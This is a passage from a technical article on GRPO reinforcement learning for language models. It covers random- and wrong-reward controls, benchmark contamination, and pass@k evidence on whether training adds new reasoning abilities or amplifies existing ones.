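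| KL penalty computed as in GRPO | Occasional very large gradients from tokens the policy has nearly eliminated | Put β log *x* into the advantage |
| Sampling and training programs disagree | The two give different probabilities for the same tokens, and the reward collapses after a period of progress | Match the precision, then truncate, mask or centre |

Published models differ in which of these remedies they use:

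| Model | Ratio and clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first reinforcement learning stage | ε = 10 | β = 0.001, with a new reference model every 400 updates |
| DAPO's Qwen2.5-32B | Per token, 0.2 below and 0.28 above | None |
| MiniMax-M1 | Per token, with a capped weight (CISPO) | None |
| Qwen3 Instruct, Coder and Thinking, mid-2025 versions | Per response (GSPO) | Not given |

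Qwen credits GSPO with much of the improvement in those versions of Qwen3, but has not published a comparison that separates the effect of the loss from that of the other changes to the models. All four methods still use the average score of a group as the baseline. By December 2026, attention had moved toward the mismatch between programs. Lambert devotes much of a lecture on frontier training to it, and lists two industrial uses of score centering, in StableReinforce (part of the training service Tinker) and in the model Ripple-65B.

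## Checking whether the reward did the work: random and wrong rewards

A rise in accuracy during a GRPO run doesn't prove that the reward caused it. Hundreds of updates also change a model in ways that have little to do with which answers are right. For example, its responses adapt to the prompt template and become more alike. One way to check is to repeat the run with a reward that carries no information about correctness and see how much of the gain remains.

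### Five rewards for the same model

Shao, Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that introduced GRPO, ran this control in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with groups of 16, a clipping value of 0.2 and no KL penalty. The runs differed only in the rule for earning a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems.

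| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong | The answer matches a majority answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format only | The response has something in the answer box | 13.8 |

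Rewarding wrong answers can still reinforce useful behavior. Many wrong majority answers are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them may be mostly sound. A response also has to contain a readable answer to earn the reward, so the reward is partly for format.

That explanation does not apply to the random reward. It also eventually raised scores by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%. At 0.1%, about 98% of groups contained no reward and produced no update, so only about one group in each batch of 64 questions changed the model.

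Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points from correct rewards, but almost nothing from the other rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained at most about 7 points, and some of the uninformative rewards lowered its score.

Random and wrong rewards also helped less on newer problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from either random or wrong ones. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

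### How clipping could turn noise into a push

With a random reward, the expected advantage of every response is zero. An update is as likely to raise a token's probability as to lower it, and without clipping these changes cancel on average. *Spurious Rewards* proposes that clipping keeps them from cancelling.

Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value at the start of the batch, clipping leaves only the pushes back toward that value. With ρ as the probability ratio, the average gradient for the token is therefore

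$$\mu\times\begin{cases}+\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<0.8\\ 0 & \text{if }0.8\le\rho\le1.2\\ -\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1.2\end{cases}$$

where μ is the average size of the positive advantages multiplied by how often they occur. Because the limits are proportional to the starting probability, they affect likely and unlikely tokens differently:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
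| Probability at the start of the batch | 85% | 2% |
| Upward pull begins below | 68% | 1.6% |
| Downward pull begins above | 102% | 2.4% |

The likely token can only get an upward pull, because its probability can't reach 102%. The unlikely token can get a pull in either direction, and if its probability rises by more than 0.4 percentage points, a downward pull begins to reverse the rise. Over many batches, the policy should concentrate on what it already tended to write.

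The direction of this bias is clear but its size is not, because the likely token rarely reaches its lower limit either. Its log-odds would have to fall by 0.98 to reach that limit, while the unlikely token's log-odds need to rise by only 0.19 to reach its upper limit.

The researchers tested the idea by removing clipping. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training. Without it, the average stayed about level, and accuracy did not reliably improve. However, two of their three methods of removing clipping took only one gradient step per batch, so the model had an eighth as many updates in which to change. The third method deleted clipping from the loss and kept the number of updates the same. Its results varied widely, and some runs reached high accuracy.

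### Reasoning written as code

A bias toward likely behaviour helps only if that behaviour is good. *Spurious Rewards* identifies one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and calls it code reasoning. Before training with these rewards, the model wrote a Python program in 65% of its MATH-500 responses and then made up its output, since it had no way to run code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

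Other models had no helpful coding habit to amplify. OLMo2-7B and the Llama models wrote no useful code. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its responses, but its accuracy was 21% with code and 40% without it.

Several tests suggest that the habit of using Python causes part of the gain. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen math models.

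The researchers then withheld the reward from responses that contained Python. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected if its gain came from code. But the wrong reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500, so code can't be the only useful behaviour that training brings out. Other changes may also have contributed, because if the model had written code for every problem and kept its 60.9% accuracy on responses with code, its score would have risen by only 11.5 points. One such change may be that the model wrote less repetitive text.

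### Problems that Qwen had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose instead, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that random rewards help Qwen recall memorised answers. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that benchmark problems were in the model's training data.

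Wu and colleagues tested the effect of rewards on newly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, using 700 for training and 300 for testing at each length. The answers were long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so the reward depended on how close it came. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Reversing the rewards, so that better answers earned less, quickly ruined the model's performance.

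This experiment shows that random rewards cannot replace correct ones on long decimal arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that memorization explains the gains on MATH-500. The two tasks differ in more than whether the model has seen the problems before, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong rewards, it got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama got worse at both. The researchers also copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and traced the recall to layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or weakening certain neurons there, they could raise or lower the score on contaminated problems.

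Yan and colleagues have good evidence that those layers change, but calling the change memory depends partly on an assumption. They treated problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, although a model could also start solving a problem because its reasoning or formatting improved. On LiveMathBench, which they used as a clean test, accuracy rose slightly, and the model improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They think better formatting and existing ability may explain this smaller gain.

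### Doubts about clipping

Something in training must still strengthen memory or code reasoning, and researchers disagree on whether clipping does. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, simpler reinforcement learning methods left a model's accuracy roughly unchanged, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. In a toy problem with no language model, GRPO, unlike the plain policy gradient, favoured choices that were already likely. These results support the idea that the algorithm has a bias, but not that the bias reliably improves reasoning.

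Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that the bias is too small to matter. When they repeated the random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, nearly the reverse of the earlier result. Two teams with similar settings reached opposite conclusions, which is a good reason not to trust a handful of such runs.

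Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on R1's responses, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping. That run later collapsed, but a run with clipping brought similar gains, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. Contamination could still explain the gains, because the researchers report signs of it in both the original Llama model and R1.

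Their theory also explains less than it promises. It measures how much of the push toward correct responses is lost when the rewards are random. For a group of *G* responses with *n* correct, before division by the standard deviation, the average loss is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

On average, random rewards provide none of the push toward correct responses that correct rewards would, however strong the model. The theory is more useful for explaining stability. In a group of 16, the random push on the correct responses has a standard deviation of 1.0 when 8 are correct and 0.66 when 14 are. Random rewards therefore move a strong model less, which could help it keep a gain in accuracy. But the fluctuation is just as small when only 2 are correct, so this doesn't explain why accuracy rises.

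### A starting score that was too low

Changing the prompt may produce some of the gain without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team that ran the five-reward experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. If the baseline is about 68.8% instead of 49.4%, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 2.0, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 9.7.

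Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same weakness in most of the seven popular papers they examined. The reported scores before training were well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model when the untrained model was properly tested. Better prompts, sampling settings or answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without changing the model's parameters.

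These subtractions are rough, because a better prompt might also help the trained model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM…* raised this objection, and the critics agreed that the proper comparison would retest every model in the same way.

### Random rewards on fresh problems

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, autumn 2026) reopened the question by finding gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The experiments used saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its original training, including one from the end of general pretraining and another from after 5 billion more tokens of mid-training on more specialised data.

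They generated responses with each version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same responses and rewards, 16 times for each combination.

| Source of responses | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | Before mid-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Before mid-training | After 5 billion tokens | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
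| After 5 billion tokens | Before mid-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| After 5 billion tokens | After 5 billion tokens | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the quality of the responses can't fully explain the effect. What the model learned before reinforcement learning also matters. Recall of leaked answers is an unlikely explanation because the problems were new, although mid-training may have included problems of the same type.

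The best scores are much less informative than the averages. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, but the average gain over its 16 runs was 4.5, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Picking the best run by its test score also uses information about the correct answers, which the random reward did not. The average gain of 13.7 points in the last row is better evidence, because one lucky run can't account for it.

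Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens, using a version of the model from later in mid-training, which initially scored 20.5%. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. Neither prompt contained a problem, so the instruction alone must have brought out behaviour that some random updates then strengthened.

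Correct rewards still mattered for less developed versions of the model. They produced clear gains in versions from late in pretraining, where random rewards helped little, but neither helped much in versions from early in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because the competing studies use different prompts, clipping and models. The new results fit that view, and several of the proposed causes could operate at once.

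### Training on a single example

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) keeps the reward correct but trains the model on only one problem, which it attempts over and over. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 for the full training set.

A model can't learn algebra, geometry and probability from one problem, so most of this gain must come from knowledge and habits it already had. The random-reward run gained 21.4 points, so only the remaining 4.6 might depend on knowing the correct answer. The method often failed on models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links such surprising results to how well a model already matches the task.

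The choice of example may still matter. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects worked better than any natural one. That difference would not appear if every update had the same effect.

### What to look for in a reported gain

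Training with a right-or-wrong reward improves a model partly through elicitation, which means bringing out ability the model already had, and almost any update may be enough to do this. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with the default prompt, random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain on MATH-500 that correct rewards did. This is an extreme case, since OLMo2-7B improved only with correct rewards.

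Elicitation may also explain why reversing many of the rewards did little harm to Qwen2.5-7B but made Llama collapse. Elicitation is a particular problem for studies that use older benchmarks to compare a Qwen model before and after training. Comparisons between two training methods are safer if both start from the same model, because both can benefit from elicitation.

A convincing claim that the reward improved reasoning should include these controls:

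- A random-reward run with the same model, prompt and number of updates, repeated several times. The average matters more than the best run.
- A model from a second family, preferably one whose pretraining data is public, so that others can search it for the test problems.
- Test problems written after the model's training data ends, or generated from scratch. These should resemble the original benchmark, so that a change of task doesn't look like the effect of contamination.
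- A starting score measured with a prompt and settings that suit the untrained model, with enough room to finish its answers. The trained model should get an equally careful test.

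## Checking whether the model gained new abilities

If the controls show that a correct reward produced the gain in accuracy, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers call the second case amplification, or sharpening. Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish the two, because a rise from 0% to 50% on one problem adds as much to the average as a rise from 10% to 60% on another. The usual test is to give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and compare the pass@*k* scores.

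### Two curves that cross

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 problems. The base model solves 40 of them in 50% of its attempts and another 40 in 2%, and it never solves the remaining 20. After training, it solves the first 40 in 95% of its attempts. Of the second 40, it now solves 20 in 10% of its attempts and never solves the other 20.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
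| 1 | 20.8% | 40.0% |
| 8 | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| 32 | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| 64 | 69.0% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 79.8% | 60.0% |

The trained model is nearly twice as accurate on one attempt, but with more attempts its curve flattens at 60% while the base model's keeps rising toward 80%. The curves cross just after 32 attempts.

A crossing shows that the trained model lost some problems, but it may also have gained others. If training had also raised 10 of the 20 impossible problems to a 5% success rate, the trained model would level off at 70%, still below the base model. Finding gains requires comparing the two models problem by problem.

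"Never" also depends on the number of attempts. A problem with a success rate of one in 1,000 will show no success in 128 attempts 88% of the time. To use the attempts well, researchers draw *n* responses, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible selections of *k* responses that contain a correct one. With 3 correct responses out of 128, pass@64 comes to 88%.

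### The case for amplification

Shao and colleagues, who introduced GRPO, found in their first run that training raised the accuracy of majority voting on GSM8K and MATH but did not raise pass@*k*. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%, so a vote over many attempts picks the wrong answer. If training changes these shares to 45% and 30%, the vote picks the right one, but pass@64, the chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts, is practically 100% both before and after training. They concluded that training had promoted correct answers the model already gave, without improving its fundamental abilities. They suspected that their simple sampling method and their reuse of questions from fine-tuning partly explained this.

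Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested many more models. In mathematics, they compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained with GRPO or a close variant. They used six benchmarks and up to 1,024 responses per problem, with the same prompt for both models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results on programming and visual mathematics followed the same pattern.

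They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed both measures during the run:

| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

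Accuracy rose while the share of problems within the model's reach fell, but most of the fall on new problems came late in training, when the model was overfitting. With 128 problems per update, 450 updates amount to about 29 passes over the training set. Between updates 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones. Training on a larger set of problems might have kept more problems within reach.

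The base model does not always overtake the trained model when both get many attempts. On MATH-500, Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning methods, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model with 256 attempts per problem.

Their comparison of individual problems supports amplification more directly. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

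They then checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's responses. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, based on the average log-probability of its tokens. The trained model's responses to two AIME problems had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical responses. This is weak evidence because it covers only two problems and because an average over tokens can easily hide the one step that matters. If a 1,000-token response depends on one step that the base model would take once in 10,000 tries, that step raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

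The test can detect new abilities. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions written by R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. GRPO, by contrast, reinforces only what the policy itself writes.

Loss of variety explains part of the crossing, but apparently not all of it. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its responses were as varied as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems but still fell behind. Training with 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 also helped a little.

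### What happens when the starting rate is near zero

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Youssef Mroueh of IBM works out how far an idealised form of GRPO can raise the success rate on one problem. In each round, training finds the best possible policy for the GRPO objective without clipping. If *p*ₙ is the success rate after round *n*, and *p*_ref is the reference model's, the result can be written in log-odds as

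$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\delta}}$$

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each round thus starts again from the reference model's odds and multiplies them by a factor greater than 1. The square root is the standard deviation of the rewards, so the factor is largest when the previous policy almost always failed or almost always succeeded.

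With β = 1 and a reference rate of 10%, the success rate goes from 10% to 76%, then to 53%, and settles at 45%. If the success rate settles, it always settles above the reference rate, because the added term is always positive. But it may not settle. With β = 5 and a reference rate of 0.1%, it rises to 35%, drops back to 0.15%, and keeps swinging. Mroueh proves convergence only when the starting rate is close enough to the final value and β is sufficiently large.

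If the reference model's success rate is exactly zero, it stays at zero, because multiplying odds of zero by any factor still gives zero. This fits the amplification view well. But a language model gives every possible response some probability, so its true success rate is almost never exactly zero. At realistic settings, the formula predicts implausibly large gains from tiny rates. With the β of 0.04 used in the first GRPO run, it multiplies the reference odds by at least e⁵⁰ each round, which would make almost any rare success practically certain.

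Real training falls short of this mainly because the model must first produce a correct response. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 responses contains no correct one 98% of the time. Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, which raised its average success rate from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate hardly changed on problems the model had failed in all 50 attempts before training.

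The recursion also treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on easier problems can therefore help with harder ones that require the same steps, as Ran-Milo and colleagues found with their systems of equations. This makes a starting success rate near zero less of an obstacle than the recursion implies.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

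AIME answers are hard to guess in one attempt, but a program guessing random integers from 0 to 999 would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts on 64% of the problems. A base model's high pass@*k* may therefore reflect many correct answers that the model could not justify.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its final answer and its chain of thought are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and the version that the DAPO team had trained. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers report separate results for requiring one favourable verdict, a majority, or all of them. They also read some of the responses themselves, from problems where a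 model occasionally got the right answer but the judge rejected all of its reasoning.

The base model caught up with the trained one by ordinary pass@*k*, as in the earlier study. By the stricter measure, the trained model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ends. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 after many attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve or recall the easier problems, and that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers did not prepare the model for Minerva's physics.

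The result depends on the judge, whose mistakes add up over many attempts just as lucky guesses do. Suppose 10 of 1,024 responses reach the right answer by luck and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each. The problem then has a 40% chance of counting as solved. Requiring several favourable verdicts reduces this risk, unless the judge makes the same mistake every time. One judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey also missed more of a stronger model's mistakes, and a similar bias here would favour the trained model.

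Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though it rewards only answers. They assume that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, that groups are large, and that each group has mixed scores. Under these assumptions, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and faulty reasoning a negative one. This is the same selection argument used for long responses, applied to correct reasoning.

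The theorem doesn't settle which of the two views is right. It shows that correct reasoning becomes more common on a training problem where some responses already contain it, which is a useful form of amplification. Wen and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't guarantee the same for new problems.

Training also stops pushing the model toward correct reasoning once every answer in a group is right. After 400 updates in the repeated DAPO run, the model answered most of the well-learned training questions correctly almost every time. But for the median question, only about 70% of the correct answers had correct reasoning.

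In another test, which did not use the judge, they fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on responses from different stages of training. Responses from later stages produced better models, and copies fine-tuned on the final model's responses nearly matched that model's accuracy on AIME. Training had made the responses more useful for fine-tuning, but this does not show that the base model could never have written them.

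### Mathematical proofs, where guessing does not work

Formal proofs remove the problem of lucky answers, because the proof checker Lean verifies every step. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes such proofs, on 9,600 theorems. Training raised the model's pass@*k* on new theorems for up to about 16 attempts per theorem, but lowered it for many more attempts. Lucky answers therefore can't fully explain why the curves cross.

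Their explanation starts with which problems affect pass@*k* at each number of attempts *k*. Suppose training raises every success rate by a fifth. For a theorem that the model proves on average once in 512 attempts, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 rises by only 0.04 percentage points. For a theorem that it proves half the time, pass@512 was already practically 100%. Improving pass@*k* at large *k* therefore requires making rare successes more common.

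In each group, He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the starting model, then checked which had become more likely by the end of GRPO training. The most probable proofs usually had, but the rarest almost never had. Nothing in the objective favours probable proofs, so the researchers suspect the optimiser causes this bias.

They corrected it by reducing the reward for correct proofs that the model already finds likely:

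$$r_i=R_i\left(1-0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

Here *R*ᵢ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and the most probable of the *G* responses has rank 0. In a group of eight with two valid proofs, each valid proof would usually have an advantage of +1.73. If one is the most probable response in the group and the other is the least probable, their rewards become 0.75 and 0.97, and their advantages become +1.42 and +2.00. Invalid proofs still get a reward of 0, and groups whose proofs all fail or all succeed still produce no update.

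Making two or three passes over each batch also helped, but it slowed training. The first steps push the likely proofs to the clipping limit, so the later steps affect the rarer ones.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 theorems each method proved in a single pass, with 32 attempts per theorem. Each theorem was new to the model when the model reached it.

| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
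| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, three passes per batch | 8,006 |
| GRPO with the reward for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| The same reward, two passes per batch | 8,065 |

The best method proved 358 more theorems than the untrained model with the same number of attempts. All the modified methods used a KL penalty five times as strong as plain GRPO's, which may explain part of the best method's lead over plain GRPO. The researchers chose nearly all the theorems because an earlier large search had found proofs for them, so the experiment is better evidence that the trained model can prove more theorems in a fixed number of attempts than that it can find proofs that were previously impossible.

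### Responses outside the group

Rewarding rare successes helps only when a group of sampled responses contains one. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) look at the responses that the model did not sample. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted this University of Hong Kong paper in 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*你的模型越训越「不敢想」*, 2026).

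Their analysis treats every possible response as a separate option with its own score, called a logit, from which the model computes its probability. One update changes the logit of response *i* by

$$\Delta h_i=\eta\,\big(A_i-C\,\pi_i\big),\qquad C=\sum_j A_j$$

where η is the learning rate, π*ᵢ* is the response's probability, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage, or zero if it was not in the group. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so *C* is zero and the logits of all unsampled responses stay the same. In a real network, updates to other responses also change them, but nothing in those changes depends on whether the unsampled responses are correct.

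Dividing the advantages of correct responses by 10 makes *C* negative. In the group with two correct responses out of eight, it is −3.12. An unsampled response with a probability of 1% then gains 0.031 times the learning rate. Unsampled wrong responses gain in the same way, so the change preserves variety among responses without favoring correct ones.

Yu and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Dividing the positive advantages by 10 restored pass@256 to about the base model's level, but training could later become unstable. Multiplying them by 10 made the responses nearly uniform and reduced pass@*k*. Their final method, A-GRAE, therefore lowers the weight of correct responses only while the average reward is low. It also shifts weight from easy problems to hard ones as the reward rises.

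| Method | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 96.3% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.5% | 95.0% | 10.3% | 46.7% |
| DAPO | 75.0% | 94.3% | 12.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO with A-GRAE | 78.3% | 96.5% | 11.3% | 56.7% |

On MATH, A-GRAE recovers most of the coverage that GRPO lost. On AIME 2025, it beats the base model by 10 points, but that is only three problems, and DAPO gained two problems without A-GRAE. These scores count any correct final answer, even if the reasoning is wrong, and random guessing would score about 23% on AIME with 256 attempts per problem. The results are stronger evidence that the loss of coverage can be avoided than that the model gained new abilities.

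### Longer runs and familiar methods

Some researchers think the earlier experiments stopped too soon. NVIDIA tested this in 2025 with ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers saw new patterns of reasoning emerge but acknowledged a loss in pass@*k*. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* states that the longer training expanded what the models could solve, but that improvement stalled after thousands of updates and performance could even decline. The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* also cites work that found solutions after reinforcement learning that were absent from the base model.

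Results from 2026 are still mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all of them within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. Short training mainly improved formatting, while longer training also improved reasoning modestly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of training problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

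*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled what models knew before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning them on synthetic arithmetic problems. Some of these problems suit working forward from the start, and others suit working backward from the result. One model learned only the forward method, one only the backward method, and one a mixture of both. The fine-tuned models solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. Reinforcement learning then improved their results on problems with six to nine steps, but the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, and neither learned the method it lacked. The model that knew both did better because it learned which one to use.

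Most of this evidence comes from small models and short runs. Mroueh's model had 0.5 billion parameters, the model in the GSM8K check had 1.5 billion, and those in the Hong Kong experiments in the table had 7 billion. In the work by He and colleagues, training made one pass over the theorems. The longest run Yue and colleagues did themselves had 450 updates, while R1-Zero had 10,400 and a far larger base model. The main exception is DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, which both sides cite. None of these results establishes a limit on what much larger runs can do.

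### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

One open question is whether the base model's rare correct answers come from correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues read such responses by hand for a 7-billion-parameter base model and its trained version. On the six hardest solvable AIME 2024 problems, the base model produced at least one correct chain of thought for five problems, and the trained model for four. They had first removed problems that seemed easy to guess, and the two models' curves still crossed. Wen and colleagues found a lasting lead for the trained model, but they used a 32-billion-parameter pair and an automated judge. Having people read the larger models' responses without knowing which model wrote them could resolve much of the disagreement.

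The two sides also report different results for programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely. Yue and colleagues found the usual crossing with two models, one of them DeepCoder-14B. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1 also stayed ahead of its starting model on the latest version they tested, where its lead came only from medium and hard problems. Both findings can be true because the models were trained differently. Together they suggest that losing coverage is common but not inevitable.

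Other disagreements concern what counts as an ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.08% of its attempts and has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time, which looks like amplification by the pass@*k* test. On a problem with 40 such steps, the same training raises the success rate from less than one in a million to 13%. This looks like a new ability, because the base model would almost certainly fail all 1,024 attempts.

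For this reason, saying that a model "could already solve" a problem has no clear meaning without a number of attempts. If any nonzero chance of success counts as ability, reinforcement learning adds almost nothing, since nearly every response has some probability. But if ability means success within a practical number of attempts, a model gains new abilities wherever training makes rare successes common. The results in *Select and Improve* are similarly ambiguous, because its models solved longer problems than before, but only with methods they already had.

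The right definition depends on how the model will be used. A person who asks a question once and can't check the answer benefits from a higher pass@1, even if the base model would have answered correctly after 500 tries. For formal proofs or well-tested code, a program can check hundreds of attempts and keep one that works, so a model that lost coverage may be the worse choice. Coverage also matters for further GRPO training, which needs occasional successes to learn from.
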